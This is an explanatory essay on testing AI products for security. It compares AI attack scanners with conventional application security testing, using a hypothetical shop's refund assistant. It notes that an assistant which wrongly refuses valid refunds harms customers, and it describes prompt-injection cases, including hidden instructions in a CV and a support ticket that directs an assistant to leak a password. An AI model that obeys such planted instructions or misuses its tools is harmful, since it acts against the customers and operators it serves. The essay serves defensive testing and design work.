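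For now, it recommends cleaning up training data, which it calls "WHAT piles", and managing risk with good assurance processes, which are repeatable checks that give people grounds for trusting how a system was built. McGraw explains in Decipher's *Q&A* that a programmer who knows how to do something writes instructions for it, and one who doesn't can train a machine on a big pile of examples of what he wants. The piles behind today's models come largely from the internet and contain errors and deliberately poisoned data.

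Architectural risk analysis is one such process, and the institute had already carried one out. In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) divided a generic machine-learning system into components, followed the flow of information between them and considered what could go wrong in each. In his slides on the work, McGraw counts 78 risks. The shop could do the same on a small scale by asking who can alter a delivery note, where the assistant sends customers' messages and what the refund tool accepts.

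The shop would soon reach parts of the system it cannot inspect. When the institute adapted its generic model to large language models, four of the nine components ended up inside a black box, according to Decipher's interview. The company that trained the model had already chosen the data and decided when training was finished. Anyone who rents the model accepts those decisions, so the shop cannot clean the training data, which it has never seen.

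This gives advocates of attack testing their best reply to the institute. Almost the only way a buyer can examine the hidden part of the system is to try inputs and study the outputs. Even when a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are public, there is not much to read in them, so the inside of a model has no close equivalent to the code reviews that improved software security after 1998. This reply works for the shop, but it is a much weaker excuse for the company that trained the model, which can inspect its own data.

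A company can also carry out every activity that BSIMM records and still sell a product with a serious security hole. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, notes that penetration testing can find critical weaknesses that even highly qualified in-house teams have missed. It therefore recommends making active attacks central to security audits rather than relying only on checklists. But it also says, as McGraw probably would, that such tests build on in-house security work and cannot replace it.

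*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), published in October, is more careful than the benchmarks the institute attacks. It uses repeatable experiments, explicit scoring rules and an automatic judge validated against human judgements. It also tells readers to interpret its metrics together with the rate at which a model gives unsafe answers without any jailbreak. But it still measures models against a selection of jailbreaks, so a shop can't use it to find out whether strangers can get refunds.

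### Limiting what a fooled model can do

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives a technical reason to start from the design. David C, a technical director at the centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. On a badly written website, a visitor can type SQL into a form that asks for his name, and the database will carry out the command. David C worries that security people see the resemblance and expect a similar fix.

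SQL injection can be prevented because a database can treat commands and data differently. In a parameterised query, the programmer fixes the command first and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets that text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives one sequence of tokens, which are small units of text, and predicts the next one. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV in which the applicant has hidden an instruction to approve him. The model receives the recruiter's request and the hidden instruction as the same kind of text. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to give priority to the recruiter, but these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

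David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its special rights for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary one, but a model will always be open to confusion. He therefore wants designers to assume that an attacker who controls the model's input can use every tool it has, and to limit the damage with ordinary code, which can't be persuaded to behave differently. If the remaining risk is too high, the job may not suit a language model.

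One rule he likes, which came out of an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model reads text from someone, its rights should drop to that person's rights. If the shop followed this rule, an assistant reading a customer's message could do only what that customer may do, so no wording would get it to refund a stranger's order. The rule can be inconvenient. A courier has no right to refund anything, so an assistant that has read a courier's note would have to refuse a refund even to an honest customer. The shop could avoid this by having ordinary code extract the delivery date from the note and pass only the date to the model.

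David C also distrusts filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a message in endless ways. Ranum's complaint about enumerating badness applies here almost unchanged. But David C's argument poses a problem for the Berryville Institute's comparison with 1998, because software security advanced partly through structural fixes for problems such as SQL injection, and prompt injection may not have one.

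Advocates of attack testing can answer that somebody has to check whether the limits work. The refund tool's ownership check, for example, is code and may have bugs. David C also recommends techniques that make injection harder, and attacking a product is the obvious way to learn how much harder. He expects attackers to need several tries and advises logging failed tool calls to catch them early, and a test attack would show whether anyone notices it.

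The reply succeeds, but it changes what is worth testing. If designers should assume that some injection will always work, the shop learns little from one more prompt that makes the assistant print a silly phrase. It learns much more from an attempt to get money out of the refund tool once the assistant has been fooled. David C's own history of SQL injection supports both sides. Websites adopted better defaults after a decade of break-ins, so attacks did lead to better design, but they harmed the victims. Authorised tests could have led to the same improvements with less harm if anyone had acted on them.

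### Harm without an attacker

A team can study its design and its likely attackers and still overlook people. For his book on threat modelling, Shostack collected every serious classification of attackers he could find. In *Who Are We Kidding with Attacker-Centered Threat Modeling?*, he notes that all of them left out children, who are very good at getting round the limits parents set on their phones. They also left out relatives and former partners. An abuser who sees a call to a domestic-violence hotline in a phone's call history may become more violent, but a visible gap in the history can be dangerous too. A team is unlikely to notice this problem unless it thinks about the person who made the call.

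Shostack's examples still involve someone who means to get round a control or hurt another person. Many failures of AI products involve no such person, and McGraw's slides make the same point about some security risks. Suppose the shop's assistant handles 200,000 valid refund requests a year and wrongly refuses one in 500, perhaps because the customer's English is poor. That leaves 400 people without money they were owed. An attack scanner would miss these cases because it tests for refunds the assistant should have refused. An assistant that refused everybody would get a perfect result. A shop that makes its assistant stricter after each successful attack could therefore lower its attack success rate while harming more of its customers.

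*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, describes a similar case at Google in February 2024. Gemini was adding hidden diversity terms to users' image requests so that a request for a company boss would not always produce a white man. As a result, users who asked for Nazi-era German soldiers got a multiracial group. A safeguard caused the failure, and an ordinary request was enough to trigger it.

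Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. They compare AI failures with the accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Researchers found that routine practice contributed to both. On this view, testers should examine the organisation that built a model and the society that uses it, as well as the model's output. The public events mostly let people judge systems that companies had already built, and gave them no say in systems still under development. Singh and colleagues would start from people's everyday experiences of harm, early enough to change the product. They consider testing by prompts valuable but object to how much it leaves out.

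The choice of testers affects which problems go untested. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, studied six exercises, five on models or chatbots from large companies and one at the hacker conference DEF CON. The aims were often as vague as finding "harmful" behaviour. The organisers hoped this would produce a wide variety of attacks, but some testers with limited time kept returning to whatever was easiest to provoke, so harder problems could go completely untested. Teams of hand-picked experts explored different risks in more depth. Language models used as attackers depended on classifiers that recognised only certain kinds of offensive reply. Examples of the findings were published for only half of the exercises.

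These exercises date from the early years of chatbots, and a scanner that works through a fixed list does not drift towards easy prompts as bored human testers can. But its developers chose the list, and they were probably more familiar with jailbreaks than with customers who write poor English. Feffer and colleagues propose questions for organisers to answer, including why they put one weakness ahead of others and whether the testers' resources resemble those of a real adversary.

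*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) goes further, proposing that red teaming be a shared exercise in criticism at seven stages, from the first idea for a product to its retirement. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. At the design stage, it would consider whether people might rely on the product too much. The exercise would involve lawyers, managers and subject experts, and Majumdar and colleagues do not want it to become a hunt for "gotcha" results.

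### How well the replies work

Attack testers can reply that their tools already catch some failures that involve no attacker. Singh and colleagues themselves observe that people in AI often use "adversarial" for any test under extreme or unexpected conditions, including tests for bias and factual errors. Garak's probe for invented software packages, for example, looks for a mistake that can hurt a programmer who asked an innocent question. This is true, but the probe can find that mistake because it shows up in a single answer. To find out whether customers with poor English get fewer refunds, the shop has to compare many ordinary conversations and know something about the people in them.

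A more modest reply is that finding wrongful refusals is somebody else's job. A security scanner looks for security failures, and the shop can find wrongful refusals through complaints and ordinary quality tests. This works as a defence of scanners, but not of "AI red teaming" in the sense that governments have used. The American executive order of October 2023, since revoked, defined the term to include searches for discriminatory output and unforeseen behaviour. Feffer and colleagues use "security theater" to describe red teaming as an answer to every possible risk, and they accept that companies may use it effectively as one method among several.

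Starting from harm works less well than taking the attacker's view when nobody can report the harm. Before the first theft there is no victim to interview, and some victims never find out they were harmed. A customer wrongly told that the refund period is over, for example, may believe it. The programme that Majumdar and colleagues propose is also so broad that it includes much of ordinary good management. A small shop that tried to follow all of it might never test the refund tool.

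### The Hackers' Almanack

The organisers of DEF CON, who also organise AI red teaming, have criticised the practice. In early February 2025 they released their first *Hackers' Almanack*, a report on the previous summer's conference, according to Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025). The *Almanack*'s chapter on AI is titled "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". Its editors complain that a collection of great hacks has not made systems secure. They want developers to decide systematically what an AI system should and should not do, and then to run tests that include attacks.

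Sven Cattell, who ran the conference's public red-teaming events in 2023 and 2024, contributed the central argument. He would begin with the uses people want from a model and the restrictions they want to place on it, and explicitly not with the harms it could do. His reason is that the documents that should describe what a model is for are fragmentary, so an outsider who finds odd behaviour often can't tell whether it is a fault. He also thinks no company can afford to test every use, so he would adapt the disclosure programmes of ordinary software, in which outsiders report flaws and the owner has a procedure for dealing with them. A good report would describe the flaw and include statistical proof that a restriction is too easy to break. He wants breaks to be expensive and short-lived, but doesn't expect models to become unbreakable.

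Cattell tried the idea at his 2024 event. The companies that made the models told participants what the models should do and gave them feedback on their reports. Nearly 500 people took part, and 48 of them shared $7,850 in rewards. The top earner had never heard of model evaluations before. Cattell says that participants wrote better tests for some security topics than those already available. He is judging his own event, but if he is right, the result supports attack testing with clearer instructions, which is a weaker conclusion than the chapter's title suggests.

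Cattell's order of work also depends on somebody thinking of the restrictions, which the harm-first critics could do. The editors seem to recognise this when they call for methods that consider both a system's intended use and the harm it could do if it went wrong. The shop could publish a page on what its assistant may and may not do, and ask customers for corrections before inviting anyone to attack it. If it then offered rewards for reports of valid refund requests that the assistant refused, as well as for reports of stolen refunds, it would hear about both kinds of failure.

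## How AI attack scanners compare with ordinary application security testing

Apart from its language model, the online shop's support assistant is ordinary software. It has a chat page, a login, an order database and its two tools, and established security testing methods still work on most of it.

### Five established methods

Static application security testing (SAST) searches source code for weaknesses without running it. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021) compares a SAST tool to a human code reviewer. Because the tool works from the code, it can report the file and line of a suspected problem, and developers can use it as soon as they have written something. It is good at recognising dangerous patterns, such as a database command built from a visitor's text, but poor at checking access control, the rules about who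 may do what, partly because a missing rule leaves no suspicious line to find. According to OWASP's *Source Code Analysis Tools*, an archived page, such tools also raise many false alarms and frequently miss faults in configuration, which is not part of the code. The shop's instructions to its assistant are a kind of configuration, and a SAST tool would probably process them only as a block of text.

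Most programs include libraries, which are packages of code that other people wrote. Dependency checking lists a product's libraries and compares their versions with databases of known vulnerabilities. It can't find a flaw that nobody has reported. Black and colleagues recommend checking continually, because someone may report a new flaw in old code at any time.

Fuzzing sends a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs and saves any that make it crash. Some fuzzers alter valid inputs, and others build new ones from a description of the correct format. The format matters because a program that expects a date, for example, will reject random characters before they reach the code that handles leap years. Inputs that follow the date format can get further.

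Dynamic application security testing (DAST) attacks a running application from outside, without needing its source code. A web scanner fills in forms and sends requests, then looks for signs of a vulnerability, such as the name of an internal database table in an error message. If an input produces an unusual response, the scanner may try variations of that input. Its report shows the request and the response, and a developer then has to find the faulty code.

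Penetration testers combine tools with their own judgement, usually within agreed limits. They can link several small weaknesses and show what an intruder could do with them.

An AI attack scanner resembles dynamic application security testing (DAST) more than any other ordinary testing method. Both need only a running target, send it hostile inputs, and judge it mainly by its responses.

| Method | What it examines | What it needs | What it reports |
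|---|---|---|---|
| SAST | Source code or compiled code | The code | File, line and type of possible weakness |
| Dependency checking | Libraries inside the product | A list of components and versions | Known flaws in those versions |
| Fuzzing | How a running program handles unexpected input | A way to feed it many inputs | Inputs that crashed it |
| DAST | A running application, from outside | An address and often a test account | Requests that exposed a weakness, with the responses |
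| AI attack scanner | A model or an application containing one, from outside | A connection and some idea of what counts as failure | Successful attacks and their success rates |
| Penetration test | A system, within an agreed scope | Permission, skilled people and time | Weaknesses, the testers' route and the consequences |

The guidelines that Black and colleagues wrote for NIST, the US standards agency, do not cover the testing of machine-learning code. They list such code, along with control systems and cryptographic software, as needing specialised tests in addition to the minimum, so the shop would still need the ordinary tests.

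### Where the resemblance to DAST ends

A request that makes a shop's website show somebody else's order will usually do so again, but the shop's AI assistant may refuse a request three times and comply the fourth. Ordinary programs can be unpredictable too, and Black and colleagues note that a failure may be hard to trace when several processes run at once. But variation is normal in a language model, so OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a public guide, recommends running each test several times, with the same model version, instructions, tools and permissions that customers will get.

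Failures are also harder to define. A fuzzer can count a crash as a failure, because programs shouldn't crash. Black and colleagues credit dynamic testing with few false positives, if any, but that isn't guaranteed for a detector that has to interpret language. The OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of a prompt that asks for someone's phone number and a detector that looks for any series of digits. That detector would also flag the shop's order numbers. The guide recommends that testers judge severity in context, for instance by considering whether a price quoted by a chatbot would be legally binding.

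Some AI failures leave clear evidence. A tester can ask the assistant to fetch a web address that only the tester knows. If a request then arrives at that address, the assistant or one of its tools must have acted on the instruction, whatever the assistant replied.

Testers of ordinary software can measure how much of its code their tests run. Black and colleagues recommend running at least 80 per cent of a program's statements, though they warn that even very high coverage guarantees little. Code coverage tells testers almost nothing about a language model, because a polite question and a successful attack run largely the same code and differ in how the model's learned weights process the words. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests deciding in advance which threats and parts of the system to test, and how thoroughly, then reporting every gap as a finding.

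A DAST finding usually describes a fault that is either present or absent, but an AI attack scanner reports a rate, which makes a fix harder to confirm. Suppose an attack works on 7 per cent of attempts and the shop adds a filter. The tester repeats the attack ten times and it always fails. If the attempts are independent, a useless filter would produce that result about 48 per cent of the time (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48). She would need 42 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Even then, she could conclude only that the filter probably has some effect.

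AI weaknesses often need a different kind of fix. When a DAST tool finds an SQL injection, a programmer can usually rewrite one database query. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) contrast such small code changes with AI weaknesses that have no known fix. Researchers have made little progress against adversarial examples, such as images altered to fool a classifier, in over a decade of study. A company that trains its own model can retrain it to resist an attack. The shop rents its model, so it is more likely to add a filter, reword the assistant's instructions or limit what the assistant can do.

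Conventional security has a few unpatchable problems too. Sinha and colleagues mention Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and the protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks, which is insecure but too entrenched to replace. In such cases engineers block known attacks where they can, make new ones harder to carry out and add layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues suggest recording an unpatchable AI weakness as a class and each working form of it as a separate vulnerability, as existing catalogues do for ordinary software. The shop could then mark three attacks through delivery notes as blocked and still list prompt injection through those notes as an open problem.

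A fix may also stop working when the supplier updates the model. Black and colleagues suggest that developers can repeat automated tests whenever a programmer submits a code change, but a model update changes the assistant without triggering those tests. The shop therefore also needs to scan on a schedule or, if the supplier offers a fixed version of the model, rent that and scan again before switching. An ownership check inside the refund tool doesn't have this problem, because it is ordinary code that works the same way whichever model calls it.

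### The shop's assistant under each method

Suppose the assistant has four flaws. The refund tool does not check who owns an order. One of the site's libraries has a published vulnerability. The chat page displays the assistant's replies without neutralising code in them, so a script in a reply could run in a reader's browser. The assistant also obeys instructions that a customer hides in a message.

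The table shows what each method should find in its usual form, which for DAST means without any added AI features. The entries are inferences from how the methods work, and a particular tool could do better or worse.

| Method | No ownership check on refunds | Vulnerable library | Unsafe display of replies | Instruction hidden in a message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAST | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely, if set up for it | No |
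| Dependency checking | No | Yes | No | No |
| Fuzzing | Unlikely | Possibly | Unlikely | No |
| DAST | Only with a tailored test | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| AI attack scanner | Possibly | No | In part | Likely |
| Penetration test | Likely | Possibly | Likely | If the testers know AI attacks |

The missing ownership check causes no crash or error message. The refund tool receives a valid order number, issues the refund and reports success, so a fuzzer or standard DAST scan would find nothing to flag. A DAST tool could catch the fault if someone created two customer accounts and specified that neither may refund the other's orders. A penetration tester would try such a refund by hand, and a reviewer could also find the fault by reading the code. Black and colleagues recommend manual review for small, risky pieces of code, typically under 100 lines, and suggest asking, among other questions,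 whether the software requires authorisation when it should.

An AI attack scanner might persuade a shop's assistant to refund a stranger's order, which would show the shop how serious the fault is. But if the assistant refused every time, the scan would miss the fault, even though the refund tool would be just as insecure. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing such tools without the model, by sending crafted calls directly to the layer that should check permissions. It also warns that a control that exists only in the system prompt is not enforced against prompt injection.

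The vulnerable library is the easiest of the four to find. Dependency checking finds it by looking up its version number, while a fuzzer or DAST scan detects it only if some input reaches the faulty part and has a visible effect. Garak's probe for invented software packages doesn't find it, because it tests which packages the model recommends, not which libraries the shop has installed.

Both kinds of tool have trouble detecting unsafe display of a model's replies. SAST can follow data through a program and flag a page that shows untrusted text, but someone may have to configure it to treat the model's replies as untrusted. An ordinary DAST tool submits a harmless script through a form and checks whether the page that comes back would run it. In an AI product, the script has to pass through the model, which may refuse to repeat it or may paraphrase it. An AI attack scanner can often get the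 model to write the script, but if it connects to the model's programming interface instead of the chat page, it can't check whether a browser would run the result. A penetration tester can try both getting the model to write the script and opening the reply in a browser.

Conventional tools have little chance of finding the hidden instruction, because no line of code is obviously wrong. The assistant is supposed to read customers' messages, and a model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, as the NCSC's comparison with SQL injection showed. The OWASP AI Exchange describes a similar case, in which someone submits a support ticket containing white text on a white background. The text instructs the assistant to retrieve a database password and include it in its answer. The suggested detector checks whether the assistant called the password tool and then used any tool that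 sends data outside. The shop could monitor its refund tool in the same way.

The scanner also has to enter its text where a customer would. If it types only into the chat box, it won't test an instruction that arrives in a delivery note. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends sending test inputs along the same route as real untrusted data, through the same filters, and says this may require building a special testing interface.

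### A module, a discipline or a branch of red teaming

DAST vendors have added AI attacks to their products. Invicti's *LLM-based app vulnerability testing* presents a scan profile for language models as a way to catch faults that traditional web scanners were not designed to find. Escape's *LLM Security Testing (DAST)* advertises checks that run inside a customer's existing scans, with no separate profile. Rapid7's *Scan LLMs for Vulnerabilities* describes a feature that users switch on. They show the product how to reach the chatbot, for example by recording the necessary clicks, and language models run by Rapid7 analyse the results.

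These pages show how the companies want buyers to see AI scanning, but they aren't evidence that the products work well. The idea is still sensible, because a DAST product can already log in and stay logged in, and it can test the chatbot through the web page customers use. Garak users have to configure more of this by hand.

Convenient scanners can also mislead their users. Invicti warns that a scan with no findings may never have reached the chatbot, and tells users to check the log for conversations. Escape assures customers that its probes won't affect their data, because they send conversational prompts and web addresses instead of destructive commands. That is too reassuring if the agent can use tools, such as a shop assistant that issues refunds. Customers get refunds by sending it conversational messages, so a test message could also trigger one.

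Other people think AI testing needs its own discipline. NVISO, a security consultancy, argues in *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026) that test suites built for deterministic software fail when applied to AI. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, one scanner's founder had come to a similar view, having found that static analysis could not deal with a model that promised a user something it had no authority to deliver. Sinha and colleagues, who disagree with this camp, report that its members want separate centres to coordinate disclosure of AI flaws and separate reward programmes for finding them. Some also fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field.

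OWASP has written a separate testing guide for AI. The introduction in AI4SI's *OWASP AI Testing Guide Table of Contents* says that AI's unique risks require specialised guidance alongside the existing guides for web and mobile applications. This is limited support for calling AI testing a separate discipline, since mobile applications also have their own guide and are still treated as part of application security.

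Sinha and colleagues propose treating AI red teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. They argue that an AI product is one or more models surrounded by layers of ordinary software, and that attackers use whichever part is weakest. A team that tests only the model, or only the software, therefore fails to imitate a real attacker. It may also miss faults in how the parts interact, since individually secure parts can form an insecure system. Good controls can also make a secure system out of insecure parts.

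In a review of the research literature, none of the 69 papers on cyber red teams described a team exploiting an AI component, while all 99 papers on AI red teams did. But the AI papers reported no work on several standard stages of a conventional test, including scanning and vulnerability analysis. Published papers may be a poor guide to what companies do in private, so the real gap between the two kinds of team could be smaller.

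Sinha and colleagues think AI testers would gain realistic models of attackers, agreed rules for each test and established procedures for disclosing flaws. In one of their examples, researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its models, and OpenAI patched it. Google later released models with the same vulnerability, which better coordination might have prevented. They also point out that conventional red teaming has already expanded to cover the internet, cloud services and connected household devices.

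Sinha and colleagues argue that attackers don't care where a weakness is. This supports having one team examine the whole system, but it doesn't show that one tool can do so or that conventional testers already have the necessary skills. Sinha and colleagues accept this and want to add AI specialists to existing teams. NVISO objects mainly to old test methods, so the two views conflict less than they first appear to. For the shop, it is most useful to treat AI testing as a branch of security testing, because the shop's most expensive flaw is in the refund tool and its hardest flaw to fix is in the model.

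Treating AI testing as a branch of security testing does less to address harm that involves no attacker, such as a wrongly refused refund. However, Sinha and colleagues suggest consulting psychologists or sociologists when a test covers social harms.

### Combining the tests

The OWASP AI Exchange treats conventional security testing and AI security testing as separate strategies, with a third for checking that the model still performs its intended task. For agents, it advises combining AI red teaming with conventional tests, because an integrated view is "more effective than either alone". Its example is a server that supplies tools to an agent and may be open to SQL injection. An attacker who could reach that server might be able to exploit the flaw without fooling the model.

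It also says testers should first check that each control works under normal conditions. Otherwise, when an attack succeeds, they can't tell whether it defeated the control or the control never worked. The programme should also test harmless requests, since a filter that blocks attacks may also block customers.

Garak's developers, Derczynski and colleagues, also say that it does not cover weak access controls or code execution, and they recommend using it with other security tools. Garak's newer agent probe may expose a weak access control by getting an agent to misuse a tool, but it doesn't inspect the control itself. Even if garak reported no failures, the shop's ownership check and libraries would therefore still be untested.

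In 2025, Sinha and colleagues described open-source tools for AI red teaming as mostly research code that concentrated on models and ignored much of the surrounding software. That criticism is now partly out of date. Garak, for example, can attack an agent's tools, though it doesn't replace dynamic application security testing (DAST).

The shop could run SAST and dependency checks whenever its code changes, and test the refund tool directly with two dummy accounts. It could then run an AI attack scan through the chat page, planting text in delivery notes as well as typing it into the chat. If it can afford a penetration test, it should choose testers who have attacked language models before and give them the results of the earlier tests.

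### Who owns the scanners

NVIDIA, which maintains garak, and Microsoft, which maintains PyRIT, both sell AI products. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo, a company founded in 2024 that makes another widely used scanner, a free program for testing and attacking applications built on language models. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents that do office work. Promptfoo's *Securing the Future of AI* describes the company as now part of OpenAI.

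The purchase came during a small rise in deals involving AI companies. Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, reports that the trade publication counted 13 such deals among the 426 it tracked in 2025, up from eight in 2024. The count doesn't show how many of those companies made scanners.

Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promise in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* to maintain the open-source version and to support a diverse range of providers and models. They say more than 350,000 developers have used the tool. According to The Next Web, OpenAI also pledged to keep the current licence. These promises matter because OpenAI now owns a tool that its customers may use to choose between its models and its competitors'.

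Open code gives users some protection. They can read the attacks, run the program themselves and check whether the results make sense. If OpenAI neglected the project, other people could continue it from a copy. But they would have to pay for that work, and they can't make OpenAI write new attacks that expose weaknesses in its own models or keep its support for competitors' models up to date.

The purchase could still lead to more testing. A company that would never have installed a scanner may use one that comes with Frontier, and the founders say that access to OpenAI's research will help them improve the tool. Such testing is useful for finding mistakes early, but it is not independent. Derczynski and colleagues cite the British Ministry of Defence's view that a red team should offer a perspective separate from that of the "home team", and much of that separation is lost when OpenAI supplies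 the model, the platform and the scanner.

If the shop rented its model from OpenAI, it could still use Promptfoo, but it should also run another company's scanner and keep its own collection of attacks that have worked. Buying a scanner from a security vendor would avoid this conflict of interest but might create another. A vendor that also sells filters could build both products from the same list of attacks, and the filter would then perform better in the vendor's scan than against a thief. The shop should test such a filter with attacks from another source.

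## What attack testing finds and what it misses

Supporters of attack testing and supporters of design review each believe that their method finds the risks that matter. Researchers have tested such beliefs for ordinary software by using several methods on one system and comparing the results. Their findings are relevant to AI because an AI attack scanner works much like the web scanners in those studies.

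### Eleven web scanners and a group of students

Doupé, Cova and Vigna (2010), in *Why Johnny Can’t Pentest*, built WackoPicko, a website for sharing and buying photographs, with 16 known faults, and ran 11 web scanners against it. The researchers had planted the faults themselves, so they could count what each scanner missed. This isn't possible on a real site because nobody knows how many faults it has.

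The researchers ran each scanner three times. They first gave it only the site's address, and then a way to log in as well. Before the third run, a person visited every vulnerable page, uploaded a picture and bought one with a coupon, so that the scanner could record how the site worked. Even with this help, no scanner found more than six of the 16 faults, and all 11 missed eight of them. A group of students with average security skills found 15. Price was a poor guide to performance. A £125 tool found six faults, as many as one that cost at least $6,000.

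The scanners missed some faults because they never reached them. They couldn't upload a picture, for example, so they missed a fault in the upload form. In another case, a scanner reached the fault but didn't recognise it. It logged in by guessing that the administrator's username and password were both "admin", but it didn't report the weak password.

Other faults looked like normal behaviour. Customers could apply the same discount coupon repeatedly until their order cost nothing, and anyone who had the web address of a high-quality photograph could open it without an account. Doupé and colleagues explain that a tester needs to know something about the site's purpose to recognise the coupon fault. The students found that fault, but they too missed the unprotected photographs. The missing ownership check in the online shop's refund tool is the same kind of fault.

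An AI attack scanner can miss a vulnerability because its attack text never gets into a delivery note, because its detector overlooks a successful attack, or because it lacks the information to identify refunding a stranger's order as wrong.

The researchers chose the faults, so the experiment doesn't show what share of faults a scanner would miss on other sites. The scanners date from around 2009 and struggled with web forms that a current tool might handle easily. A reviewer who read the coupon rules might have spotted that fault in minutes, but the experiment didn't test this because no one reviewed WackoPicko's design before the attacks began.

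### Four methods on the same medical records systems

In his 2011 master's thesis, *Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems*, Austin compared four methods of finding security faults in OpenEMR and Tolven eCHR, two systems that American clinics use for patient records. Part of the thesis comes from a paper he wrote with his supervisor, Laurie Williams. McGraw, the critic of the "badness-ometer", had claimed that no single technique finds every kind of security fault. Austin wanted to test this because McGraw had offered experience but no data.

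Two of the methods, static analysis (SAST) and attacks on the running program (DAST), were automated. The other two were manual. In exploratory testing, people try whatever their experience suggests, while in systematic testing they follow a written plan. Other researchers had derived the plan used here from statements of what the software was supposed to do.

Williams later helped repeat the comparison on a much larger program. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) applied the same four methods to OpenMRS, a medical records system with almost four million lines of code. They wrote 131 test cases for systematic testing, based on a public security standard, and 62 students helped with the exploratory testing.

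The table shows the number of confirmed faults. The counts for systematic testing of the first two systems come from Elder and colleagues' comparison with the earlier work.

| Method | OpenEMR | Tolven eCHR | OpenMRS | OpenMRS, more severe only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 1,321 | 50 | 823 | 142 |
| Exploratory manual testing | 12 | 0 | 185 | 165 |
| Systematic manual testing | 63 | 36 | 37 | 32 |
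| Automated attacks (DAST) | 710 | 22 | 23 | 17 |

Austin reports that almost no fault turned up under more than one method. In OpenMRS the four methods together found 1,033 faults, and by the published figures more than one method found only 30 of them. Static analysis shared just one fault with the other three methods, an error page that revealed details of the system. The methods that attacked the running program overlapped more, and 26 of the 37 faults from systematic testing also appeared in at least one other method's results.

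This strongly supports McGraw's claim. A hospital that had used only static analysis on OpenMRS would have missed 210 of the known faults, 187 of them in the more severe group. People attacking the program by hand found 157 faults that no other method found, which partly answers the question about attack testing. Automated attacks, the method most similar to an AI attack scanner, found the fewest faults in OpenMRS, but 13 of the 23 were new.

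### What counts as one fault

The two studies disagree about which method is fastest. Austin found 71 faults an hour in OpenEMR and 22 an hour in Tolven with automated attacks, far more than with manual testing. He counted only the time a person spent checking the alerts, not the hours the scanner ran unattended. In the later study, student teams tried all four methods on parts of OpenMRS and reported how long each took. Exploratory testing was fastest, with an average of 2.2 faults an hour, and automated attacks were slowest, with 0.55.

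Elder and colleagues suspect that much of the difference comes from counting. Their two DAST tools raised 787 correct alerts about OpenMRS, but many pointed to the same weakness, and removing duplicates left 23 faults. The earlier work appears to have counted each correct alert as a fault. Static analysis has a similar problem. Of the 1,321 faults it found in OpenEMR, 984 were SQL injection vulnerabilities. OpenEMR sent all its database queries through one custom function that didn't check its input well enough, so repairing that function might have fixed hundreds of these faults.

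Severity depends on judgement too, and on OpenMRS that judgement determined whether exploratory testing or static analysis found more severe faults. Exploratory testing found half of the 329 faults the researchers rated as more severe. The static tools had given a high severity to 233 places where the program failed to restrict certain web requests, but the researchers moved all of them to the less severe group, partly because a DAST tool had given a similar weakness a low severity. If they had accepted the static tools' ratings, static analysis would have had 375 severe faults and exploratory testing 165.

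Results depend on the testers as much as on the method. Sixty-two students found 185 faults by exploring, about three each, and 100 of those were cross-site scripting, in which a page runs an attacker's code in another user's browser. Austin's team found no faults in 15 hours of exploring Tolven. Researchers using static tools on OpenMRS confirmed an estimated 18 to 32 faults an hour, while the student teams averaged about 1.2.

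What systematic testing finds also depends on the test plan. Austin concluded that it was the best way to find design flaws, which are problems in a program's architecture rather than mistakes in particular lines of code. However, 58 of the plan's 137 test cases concerned logging, the records a program keeps of who did what, and logging accounted for 66 of the 99 faults that systematic testing found in his two systems. In the later study, only five of the 131 test cases concerned logging, and they produced three faults. The earlier result therefore reflects the method to some extent, but it also depends a good deal on the choice of what to test for, and the same is true of results from an AI scanner's probes.

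Systematic testing still had one clear advantage in the OpenMRS results, because it was the only method to find at least one fault in every category the study covered from OWASP's list of web risks. One would expect this from testers who worked through a standard rather than relying on intuition alone.

Both studies come from the same university group, and all the systems tested hold medical records. Elder and colleagues estimate that they would need to test at least 10 to 20 more applications to draw statistically significant conclusions about which method finds more. They also left out dependency checking. Nobody knows how many faults OpenMRS has, so the study can show what each method missed that another found, but not what all four missed.

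### Static, adaptive, automated and human attacks on AI

Studies of AI attacks usually compare one kind of attack with another. An attack can be static or adaptive, and either a person or a program can carry out both kinds. For example, a person can run a static attack by pasting in a list of old jailbreaks unchanged, and a program can run an adaptive one by rewriting its attack after every refusal. Automated attacks are therefore not always static, although many default scans are both automated and static.

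In CAISI's test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, newly written attacks succeeded far more often than existing ones. A scanner with a fixed library would have sent only the existing attacks and made the agent look fairly secure.

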